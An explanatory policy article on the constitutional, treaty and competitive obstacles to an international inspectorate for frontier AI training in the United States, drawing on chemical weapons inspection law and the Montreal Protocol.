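# Legal and competitive obstacles to an international body overseeing AI production

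## What would an international body for AI production do, and why might it be impractical?

An international oversight body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an organisation that states set up to monitor, inspect or limit the building of AI systems in their territories. As of December 2026, none exists. Executives of AI companies, heads of government and the UN Secretary-General have asked for something like this since 2023. Many of them had in mind a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Critics think the idea is impractical because national constitutions and security rules would keep inspectors out, and no leading company or country would stop while its rivals continued.

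### Who produces AI, and with what

Such a body would deal mostly with frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American examples. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are produced by a computation called a training run. Software repeatedly feeds the model text, images or practice problems, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly, using thousands of specialised chips at once. The developer also needs a data centre to house the chips, skilled engineers, data and a great deal of electricity.

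Engineers measure a training run's compute, the amount of computation it uses, in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to do that much computation. Ten thousand such chips, running at a realistic 40% of their top speed, would need about a month. Training costs are large and growing, and according to the London research institute Chatham House, OpenAI's chief executive has projected that future frontier models could require $100 billion in capital per training run.

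Sovereign AI production means building AI systems under one state's jurisdiction, by its government or by companies it regulates. In practice, companies do most of it. Google and OpenAI build models, Nvidia and TSMC make the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply the cloud infrastructure. Chatham House notes that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI. A treaty binds states, so to oversee a training run at OpenAI, an international body would have to go through the US government, which would need a domestic law obliging the company to cooperate.

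### How the IAEA works

The IAEA dates from 1957. Its safeguards rest on agreements between the agency and individual states. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Under these safeguards, each state declares what material it holds and where, keeps accounts of all material that enters, leaves or stays in a facility, and sends reports to the agency. Inspectors visit the declared sites to look for discrepancies between the recorded and actual material. They compare the accounts with the operator's records, measure and sample the material, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits.

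If they conclude that a state has broken its agreement, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The board can demand a remedy and report the state to the UN Security Council. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) stresses that the agency inspects, does technical research and weighs evidence, but has no authority to punish a state or intervene directly. Sanctions have to come from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block them, or from governments acting on their own.

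Besides its policing duties, the agency issues safety standards, passes information between countries in a nuclear emergency and promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, could harm whole societies, and have led great powers to compete. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private firms lead its development, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz argues that the comparison is still worth making, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

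### Four functions

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" want different things. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new institutions into seven models, from scientific consensus-building to the enforcement of restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses four headings: scientific understanding, standards, shared benefits and collective security. Dividing the work by what a body would demand of states and developers makes it easier to judge whether that body is practical.

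- Setting standards. The body would publish common methods for testing models, definitions of dangerous capabilities and rules for reporting accidents. Each government would decide whether to write them into its own law.
- Inspecting. The body would check what developers declare about their chips, training runs and safety tests. A routine inspection is a scheduled visit to a site that a state has declared. A challenge inspection is a visit to any site, declared or not, at the request of a state that alleges a violation.
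- Licensing or capping training. Developers would need permission for a training run above a certain amount of compute, or would have to stay below a fixed ceiling.
- Sharing benefits. Countries without frontier developers would get access to models, computing power or expertise. This can serve as an inducement, much as help with civilian nuclear power gives states a reason to put up with IAEA inspectors.

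One organisation could perform all of these functions or only some of them. They partly depend on one another, because no party can trust a cap on training without a way to verify that the others are keeping to it.

### From the 2023 proposal to the 2026 call

The best-known version of the proposal came from a developer, OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build AI systems far more capable than any yet built. They proposed placing any effort above a threshold of capability or compute under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment (quoted in International Business Times, *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog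 IAEA*). The authority would have combined standard-setting and inspection with some licensing powers.

Three weeks later, on 12 June 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters that he would be favourable to an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). He also announced an advisory body to do the preparatory work. By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for a single institutional solution had faded, because the problems were too varied, the actors too many and the geopolitics too difficult. It expected a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead. The plan that Guterres endorsed that September, in remarks the United Nations published, fell far short of a nuclear-style inspectorate. It included an exchange for technical standards, a data framework and a small AI office at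 the UN.

Verification returned to the agenda in September 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The United States and China were not part of the initiative, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted. In the same week, Guterres called for "responsible pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports both statements. Aguirre heads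 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strict limits.

Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a story from the UN's own news service carried by allAfrica, reports a softer request, that states "begin discussions". In that account, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying these measures. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set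 up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks.

Compared with OpenAI's 2023 text, this list is mostly about standards and evaluation. It includes no licensing of training runs, no cap on compute and no explicit right to enter a developer's premises. "Independent oversight" could come to include inspections, but states would have to negotiate that, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

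### What exists now

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and produce one report a year summarising existing research. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts at most two days and ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Neither body may deal with military AI.

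The panel presented a preliminary report at the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, and warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). allAfrica reported Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at the meeting had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. However, the panel cannot require developers to disclose anything to it.

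The third arrangement is the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration that France launched on 9 November 2026 and that the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers who sign it promise to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models and to build in ways of shutting them down, even during training. They also agree to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Oversight stays with national authorities, and the call creates no inspectors. The signers have agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help. The original signers were nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Two weeks later President Macron put the count at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. *AI firms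 sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks means of enforcement.

### The objections

Critics raise the legal objection that inspecting a private American company would mean entering its property and examining its trade secrets. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches, and no treaty can override it. Requiring a licence to train AI models might also violate the First Amendment if courts treated the models as speech, because US courts presume that prior restraints (government bans on speech before publication) are unconstitutional. Governments also have few powers of their own that they could give to an international body. Chatham House reports that regulators cannot compel wholesale disclosure of training data, model designs or safety tests, because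 companies regard all of these as proprietary.

Security officials worry that an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a training run is what the developer declared may also learn how to copy it, or where the system is open to attack. This transparency-security trade-off is severe for AI because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Because the same companies and data centres may also serve armed forces and intelligence agencies, states would insist on a national security exclusion, a clause that lets them keep inspectors away from whatever they deem sensitive. A state that meant to cheat would use this clause to hide its violations. Chatham House considers that China cannot accept any verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes.

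The racing objection is that competition gives developers and countries a motive not to stop. A developer that pauses unilaterally only ensures that somebody else builds dangerous AI first, and the same holds for countries. Many in Washington and Beijing believe that the winner will gain a strategic advantage no rival could match, and that losing could threaten their country's existence. A treaty would not remove this motive, since each side would do best by continuing in secret while the other complied. The countries that matter most would stay out or cheat, and a limit that bound only the rest would give them the lead.

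These objections do not apply equally to the four functions. The legal and security objections apply most strongly to inspection, because inspectors would need to enter private premises and see secrets. The racing objection applies most strongly to licences and caps, which would require a leader to give up its lead. Licences and caps also face the other two objections, since courts may strike down a licence and a cap cannot be verified without inspection. Benefit sharing raises few constitutional problems, but governments will hesitate to share powerful models or chips with countries that might pass them to a rival. A standards body would not need to enter premises, handle model weights or stop training runs. Its main difficulty is that UN members usually negotiate by consensus, which Chatham House warns could reduce any agreement on AI to the lowest common denominator.

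## Could foreign inspectors lawfully enter private AI companies in the United States?

The United States has already debated this question about chemical companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit private factories as well as government sites. They carry out routine inspections of declared plants, and challenge inspections of any site if another member state alleges a violation.

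Opponents told the Senate that these visits would violate the Constitution's rules on searches, private property and the appointment of officials. The Senate still approved the treaty in April 1997, and in 1998 Congress passed a law setting out how inspections would work. Critics later raised the same three objections to biological weapons inspections, for example in the Cato Institute's *Constitutional Problems Enforcing Biological Weapons Convention*. An AI treaty would almost certainly face them too.

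### What the Fourth Amendment requires

Under the Fourth Amendment, courts normally treat a search without a warrant as unreasonable. An official's entry into a factory to check its compliance with a regulation counts as a search. The same rule applies to foreign officials, because the United States cannot give an international body a power it does not have itself.

Inspectors do not need a warrant if the owner consents. The Supreme Court expects most businesses to agree, and most inspections proceed with consent alone.

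If the owner refuses, the government can ask a judge for an administrative warrant, a court order for a regulatory inspection. The standard comes from *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). San Francisco housing inspectors had tried three times to enter a man's home without a warrant, and the city charged him with a crime for refusing. The court held that he could insist on a warrant, but that inspectors could get one without evidence against his particular home, because a city that inspects every building in a district cannot have evidence against each one. The judge instead asks whether the inspection serves a valid public purpose and follows a reasonable plan that leaves inspectors little choice about whom to search.

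In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this standard to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and rejected the agency's claim that it could enter any workplace without a warrant. The court added that, to get a warrant, the agency did not have to show that a violation was likely, only that the visit met reasonable standards set by law or regulation. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (2011) points out that the agency can obtain this warrant ex parte, meaning that the judge hears only the government. Inspectors can then return unannounced.

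In a few closely regulated industries, inspectors need no warrant, on the theory that anyone who enters such a business expects inspections. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a car junkyard, set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without a warrant must be necessary for that regulation to work, and the law must make inspections regular and limited enough to substitute for a warrant.

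The Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance had let police demand a hotel's guest register on the spot and arrest an owner who refused. The court struck it down because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. It said it had only ever treated four industries as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little read the five-to-four decision as a restriction of the earlier doctrine.

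*Patel* also described an easier way to get records. An official can issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, without probable cause, as long as the company can contest it before facing a penalty. Much of what an inspector would want from an AI company is records, such as those of chip inventories, electricity use and training runs, and officials could obtain many of these without entering a building.

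A criminal search warrant is much harder to get. The government must show probable cause to believe that it will find evidence of a crime at a particular place, and the warrant must describe the place and the things to be seized. Under *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the judge considers all the circumstances, including how reliable an informant is and how the informant got the information.

### The 1996 opinion and the 1998 law

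In September 1996 Richard Shiffrin, of the office that advises the US executive branch on constitutional law, told a Senate subcommittee that the chemical weapons inspections would be constitutional. His statement, which the Department of Justice published as *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), treated declared and undeclared sites differently.

Shiffrin expected most owners of declared plants to consent, since the chemical industry supported the treaty. If an owner refused, the government would seek an administrative warrant. It would have good grounds for one, because the OPCW chose plants by neutral criteria, owners knew that inspections were coming, and several environmental laws already regulated the plants closely. An undeclared site would probably lie outside the regulated industry, so the government might need a criminal warrant, and it would sometimes lack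 the evidence to get one.

Shiffrin argued that the United States would still be in full compliance with the Convention if the Fourth Amendment blocked a search. When a state gives access for a challenge inspection, the Convention lets it take account of its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches.

Legal scholars disputed much of this. Rotunda, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued that the chemical industry was not closely regulated in the court's sense, since the court had recognised in 1986 that Dow Chemical could expect privacy inside its buildings. Rotunda also expected court rulings against inspections to put the United States in breach of international law. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, warned that even the delay while officials sought a warrant could break the treaty's timetable and look like a cover-up. Shiffrin has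 the better argument about breach in the case of challenge inspections, because the Convention's wording is explicit. Even so, other governments may well be suspicious of a country whose courts have just kept inspectors out.

Much of the criticism concerned searches without warrants, and Congress dealt with that by requiring warrants. The law it passed in 1998 is now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. Under section 6725, the government must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". For a routine inspection it must then get an administrative warrant, by giving the judge a sworn statement that shows:

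- the Convention is in force for the United States;
- the site has a legal duty to report data and is subject to routine inspection;
- what the inspection is for, and which items, documents and areas it covers;
- the OPCW chose the site by the Convention's procedures, which for some types of plant means a weighted random draw;
- when the visit will start and end, and that it stays within the legal limits on length and number.

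If the statement shows all this, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. For most types of plant, the limit is two routine inspections a year.

Congress was stricter about challenge inspections than Shiffrin had thought necessary. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal warrant even at a declared plant, where Shiffrin would have used an administrative one. The government must give the judge the accusing state's evidence or reasons, along with any other evidence of a violation. An early version of the bill would also have barred courts from ordering an inspection stopped. Hersey and Ventura considered that bar unconstitutional, and Section 6725 does not include it.

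### Trade secrets

Even if inspectors have a warrant, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by this requirement. Rotunda argued that if the government let in inspectors who stole a company's secrets, it would be taking the company's property, and that the Convention provided no compensation. Rotunda also argued that forcing an owner to admit inspectors was itself a taking, because property includes the right to keep others out.

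The argument about entry is weaker now because the Supreme Court wrote in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) that government health and safety inspections will generally not count as takings. The argument about stolen secrets is sound, but it entitles the company to money and does not stop the inspection. Rotunda also wrote that the government may take property if it pays, but cannot make an unlawful search lawful by paying.

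Section 6713 of the U.S. Code allows a company to sue the United States if an OPCW inspector takes or reveals its confidential information, and the government cannot claim sovereign immunity. The company must give a year's notice before filing in the Court of Federal Claims, and the government uses that year to seek redress by diplomatic and other means. If the company then presents a plausible case that the inspection caused the loss, the government has to disprove it. An inspector whose conduct makes the United States liable faces at least ten years of sanctions, as does any foreign company that knowingly helped to leak the information.

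Congress could write the same remedy into an AI law, but the claims might be enormous and would be hard to judge. Suppose a foreign developer matched an American company's model six months after an inspection. The American company would have to make a plausible case that an inspector had leaked something. The US government would then have to prove that the foreign developer had built its model independently, which would be difficult when several companies are working on similar methods.

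It would be better to limit what inspectors can take away. The 1998 law bars sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad, and a similar rule could bar inspectors from copying model weights or removing them from the site. The law also keeps inspectors away from research data unless the Convention requires access. That exclusion would not suit AI, because the training records that inspectors would come to see are research data.

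The U.S. Code's *Inspections* subchapter also lets the President reject individual inspectors whose participation would put national security or the country's economic well-being at risk, and no court may review the decision. Rotunda warned that the OPCW's Executive Council could overrule such objections.

### Foreign officials using American authority

In testimony that the Federalist Society printed as *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997), John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that the Convention violated the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, which he thought was a more basic problem than the Fourth Amendment. Anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer of the United States. The President must appoint senior officers with the Senate's approval, and Congress may let the President, a court or a department head appoint junior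 ones. OPCW staff choose and search American sites, but no American official appoints them or can dismiss them. Voters who dislike how the staff behave therefore have nobody to hold responsible.

Yoo offered several remedies. American officials could handle the equipment, take the samples and interview the staff while the foreign inspectors watched and advised. The government could appoint the inspectors as US officers, since the Constitution does not require officers to be citizens, although anyone who also held office under a foreign state would need Congress's consent. A judge could review each request to inspect a site, with real power to refuse it.

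The 1998 law adopts part of what Yoo wanted. The OPCW needs a warrant from a judge if the owner refuses entry, and federal employees accompany the inspectors, but foreign inspectors still do much of the inspecting. It is also unclear whether a judge who "shall promptly issue" a warrant has as much freedom to refuse as Yoo wanted. The objection is serious when a warrant compels entry, but it has little force when the owner consents, because the inspectors then don't need federal authority to enter.

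An AI treaty could avoid most of the problem by having American officials check a company's machines in front of the foreign inspectors. This would sacrifice some trust, because a government that suspected the United States of protecting its own companies would not be fully reassured by checks that American officials had run.

### Does AI count as closely regulated?

AI is almost certainly not a closely regulated industry today. The Supreme Court looks for a history of government oversight and for rules comprehensive enough that owners should expect regular inspections. It held that hotels don't qualify, although they need licences, must display their rates and have to meet sanitary standards, because hardly any business would fall outside the exception if general rules like these were enough. Chemical plants had a much stronger claim than AI companies do, but Rotunda disputed that they were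 closely regulated.

Supporters of AI inspections could point to the court's remark that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Frontier AI may well pose one. Congress could also create the missing rules. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton, 1992), a study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, recommended this for the most sensitive chemical plants. It added that the draft Convention should be changed to state how often inspectors would come, because the Constitution requires that owners have notice of regular inspections. However, a law that only authorised inspections would probably not be enough. The court noted that Los Angeles had "wisely" not argued that its inspection ordinance made hotels closely regulated.

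Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejected the whole exception because it lets the government escape the warrant requirement by regulating more. Inspectors of AI companies could do without the exception, which would save them little more than a trip to court. An administrative warrant requires no evidence of wrongdoing, and the judge hears only from the government, so inspectors can still arrive by surprise.

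### A declared data centre and an undeclared one

A treaty could require the United States to declare every data centre with more than a certain number of AI chips. Even then, foreign inspectors would have no right to enter a private data centre without the company's consent unless Congress also passed a law modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

Inspectors ask to visit a declared data centre in Ohio to check that its chips and training runs match what the owner reported. The owner refuses, as the law allows. The government goes to a judge and shows that the treaty is in force, that the data centre is large enough to fall under the reporting duty, and that the international body chose the site by its published method, such as a random draw. It also lists the rooms, equipment and logs that the inspectors will examine, and the dates of the visit. The government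 does not have to suspect the owner of anything. The judge issues an administrative warrant, and the inspectors return with federal officials. An owner who still refuses them entry is breaking the law.

The government could lose if the international body had singled the company out because a competitor complained, or if the inspectors wanted to search everything on the servers. Many data centres store files for thousands of customers, who have privacy rights of their own. The warrant would therefore have to cover the chips and the records of large training runs but not the customers' files.

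Now suppose a foreign government alleges that the same company is secretly training a model in an undeclared warehouse in Nevada, and the owner again refuses entry. An administrative warrant would probably not be enough, because an accusation against one building is not a neutral plan. Under a law like section 6725, the US government would need a criminal warrant. Secret training would therefore have to be a crime under US law, and a judge would have to find probable cause to believe it was happening in that warehouse.

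According to Hersey and Ventura, the accusation would rarely be enough to satisfy an American judge. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state that requests a challenge inspection to describe its concern, but not to prove it or say where its information came from, so the judge could not tell whether the source was reliable. If the information came from spies, the accusing government would be reluctant to say more.

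However, Hersey and Ventura assumed that US officials would have only the evidence the international body passed on. Section 6725 lets officials add their own. For the warehouse, this could include electricity records, invoices for chips or a sworn statement from a former engineer. In *Gates*, the Supreme Court upheld a warrant in a case that began with an anonymous letter. US officials could therefore meet the standard, but only if the government is willing to investigate an American company on behalf of a foreign accuser.

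### What the undeclared-site gap costs

The Constitution does not forbid international inspection of private AI companies, but it sets conditions. Congress must pass a law authorizing the inspections, a judge must approve entry when the owner objects, and the sites must be chosen by a neutral method. The government must also compensate a company whose secrets an inspector takes. The Appointments Clause leaves some doubt about how much foreign inspectors may do themselves once a warrant forces the owner to admit them. None of this would prevent routine visits to declared data centres.

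A developer that wanted to break a treaty would use an undeclared site. If the evidence fell short of probable cause, inspectors could not enter the site, and the United States would have broken no rule. The accusing state would not learn whether its suspicion was correct, and it would have no remedy. This could happen even if the President never used the power to refuse inspections on national security grounds. Rotunda expected other countries to cite their own constitutions to keep inspectors out. A government that controlled its courts could do this whenever it liked.

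Pilon concluded that the treaty could not be both constitutional and effective, because the changes that would protect Americans' rights would defeat its purpose. His conclusion is too strong for declared sites, where the government can get a warrant without any evidence of wrongdoing, but it is closer to the truth for undeclared sites.

Congress has some ways to narrow the gap. Stockton proposed requiring contractors and licensees that do national security work to agree to inspections in advance. Rotunda answered that the government may not make companies give up constitutional rights in exchange for contracts or licenses, and the 1998 law forbids the practice for chemical inspections. An AI law could omit that prohibition, though companies would probably challenge the requirement in court.

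A broad reporting duty would help more. If Congress made it a crime to run an unreported data centre above a modest size, the government would need only probable cause to believe that the chips were in the Nevada warehouse and that nobody had declared them. It would no longer need evidence of what they were computing. It could make that case from power consumption, cooling equipment and purchase records, without entering the building.

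## Could a treaty bind American AI research and training?

Inspectors need a rule to check against, such as a cap on the compute a company may use in one training run. The United States could accept a cap by treaty, by an agreement both houses of Congress approve, or by an agreement the President makes alone. The choice affects how many votes the government needs, what it can demand of private companies, and how long the commitment is likely to last.

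### Three routes to a commitment

A President can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present vote for it, which means 67 votes when all 100 take part. The Senate may attach conditions, which the President must accept to ratify the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) lists arms control among the subjects the United States has traditionally handled by treaty.

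A congressional-executive agreement needs only ordinary legislation, which passes by a majority in each house. Opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes to end debate, but that is still fewer than 67. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way, and in 1972 it used the same route for SALT I, a five-year agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons. This route has a practical advantage for AI because the bill that approves the agreement can also impose the cap on companies.

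The Senate might object to losing its two-thirds vote. When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared that it would consider agreements to limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. A 1961 statute, since amended, allows such limits through either a treaty or legislation. Neither clearly covers AI, since a model that a private company trains for its customers is not obviously an armament. Courts have given little guidance. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have been a treaty, an appeals court refused to decide because it considered the question political.

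The President can also sign a sole executive agreement, which relies on the President's own constitutional powers and needs no vote. A President could use one to promise that the government would share test results or keep its own laboratories under a cap. It would not bind OpenAI or Google unless an existing law gave the President power over their training runs.

### How a later President could leave

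The Constitution sets out how the United States enters treaties but not how it leaves them, as Mulligan (2018) points out in *Withdrawal from International Agreements*. International law allows a country to leave on the agreement's terms, which often include a notice period.

In practice, Presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. On 7 January 2026 President Trump directed the United States to withdraw from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate had approved without opposition in 1992. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework* explains the mainstream legal view that a President may do this if the treaty permits withdrawal and neither the Senate's resolution approving the treaty nor an act of Congress restricts it. The Supreme Court declined to settle the matter in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), a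 challenge to President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan.

Executive agreements have been even less stable. President Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change without a Senate vote. President Trump withdrew, President Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and President Trump withdrew again.

A treaty therefore gives other countries less assurance than the two-thirds vote suggests. An act of Congress would give them more. A President who leaves an agreement cannot repeal the statute implementing it, so a cap written into American law could continue to bind American companies. Congress would have to draft the statute so that the cap did not depend on the country remaining in the agreement. Under the 1998 law on chemical inspections, for example, warrants for routine inspections would end if the country left the Convention.

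Congress can also restrict withdrawal in advance. In 2023 it barred the President from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested that restriction.

### Two votes in the Senate

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Rotunda recalls that the result seemed too close to call until shortly before the vote. In October 1999 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, failed to win even a simple majority, with 48 senators voting for it and 51 against. President Bill Clinton sought approval of both treaties, and Republicans controlled the Senate both times. Twenty-nine Republicans voted for the chemical treaty, but only four voted for the test ban.

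Part of the explanation is what the United States would have given up under each treaty. It had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, and its chemical industry supported the Convention. Opponents of the test ban argued that the country might one day need to test its warheads to make sure they still worked, and that other states could hide small tests. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but most senators refused to give up the option permanently.

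Senators would probably see a cap on AI training as more like the test ban. The cap would limit an activity in which American companies lead, and opponents would say that other countries could cheat undetected. If developers supported it, the vote might be closer. A congressional-executive agreement would be easier to pass than a treaty, but the test ban would have failed that way too, because most of the Senate opposed it.

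### What a treaty can and cannot do

A treaty cannot override constitutional rights. *Reid v. Covert* (1957) concerned American civilians whom the military had tried for killing their husbands on bases abroad. The government relied partly on an agreement with Britain that allowed such trials. The Supreme Court ruled that the women were entitled to a jury trial. Justice Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free any branch of government from the Constitution's restraints. He wrote for only four justices, but Rotunda notes that courts and scholars now generally accept his view.

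A treaty can, however, expand Congress's power over matters usually left to the states. Early in the twentieth century, two federal courts struck down Congress's protections for migratory birds because they intruded on the states' powers. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld that law, reasoning that Congress may pass laws to implement a valid treaty even on matters that the Constitution might otherwise leave to the states.

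*Bond v. United States* (2014) made this power less certain. Prosecutors had used the chemical weapons law against a woman who spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly said that the law covered such a local crime. The majority left *Missouri v. Holland* in place, while three justices wanted to limit the treaty power. An AI law would be less vulnerable to this kind of challenge, because training a frontier model is a large commercial activity that Congress can probably regulate without a treaty. Still, Congress should state plainly that the law covers private companies.

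Many treaties also have no effect in American courts until Congress acts. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the ruling was not enforceable in American courts and that the President could not make it enforceable on his own. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, later that year.

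A cap on training would almost certainly need an implementing law. Lower courts have said that a treaty cannot spend public money or create crimes by itself, and a serious cap would need both a budget and penalties. Nobody has settled whether Congress must pass such laws once the Senate has approved a treaty. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison argued about it in 1796. If Congress refused, the United States could be in breach of the treaty while its companies remained free to exceed the cap.

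### Could an international body change the cap?

A fixed cap on training compute would soon be out of date, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Many treaty designs would therefore let an international body lower the cap later. The closest American precedent for this arrangement concerns a pesticide.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out chemicals that damage it. Developed countries had to stop producing methyl bromide, which farmers inject into soil, by 2005, except for uses the member states agreed were critical. For 2005 the members approved 8,942 metric tons of critical uses in the United States. They allowed 7,659 tons of new production and expected the rest to come from existing stocks. They also said each country should take its available stocks into account when authorising new production.

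The US Environmental Protection Agency authorised the full 7,659 tons, although the country's stockpile appeared to be at least as large as its whole allowance. An environmental group sued, arguing that the agency had violated the members' decisions and therefore American law. Judge Randolph (2006), writing for a federal appeals court in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, rejected the claim. He held that decisions the members took after the United States ratified the Protocol were political commitments that American courts could not enforce.

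Randolph imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. If the three countries' representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he argued, nobody would think that American law had changed. If such decisions were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed others to amend a treaty without the Senate. The court read the statute and the Protocol as attempting neither, so it did not decide whether Congress may do so.

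The members' decisions may still have had force between governments. In *NRDC v. EPA* (Opinio Juris, 2006), a lawyer who had served on the US delegation reported never having heard anyone suggest that the decisions entirely lacked legal force.

Suppose an AI treaty set a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, Congress wrote this figure into law, and the international body later lowered the treaty's cap to 10²⁵. A company that then used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would break no American law, although the United States might be violating the treaty.

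Congress could try to close this gap by declaring that future changes to the cap take effect automatically. The Clean Air Act does something similar for the Montreal Protocol by defining it to include formal "adjustments" that the members adopt. The critical-use decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not have to rule on that arrangement. For the methyl bromide phase-out, Congress more cautiously tied American rules to the schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. Congress could also vote on each change to an AI cap, which would be the safest method legally and probably the slowest.

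A better compromise would be for Congress to let an American agency set the cap within stated limits, after considering what the international body had decided. An American official would then make the rule, and American courts could review it.

### What an American regulator would need

According to Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how restrictions on AI would fare in American courts, no agency now has this power. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worries about AI escaping human control, and the study favours restrictions. In its introduction to Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the institute's title for the project, the institute cautions that the topic is outside its team's expertise and that the analysis is only a starting point.

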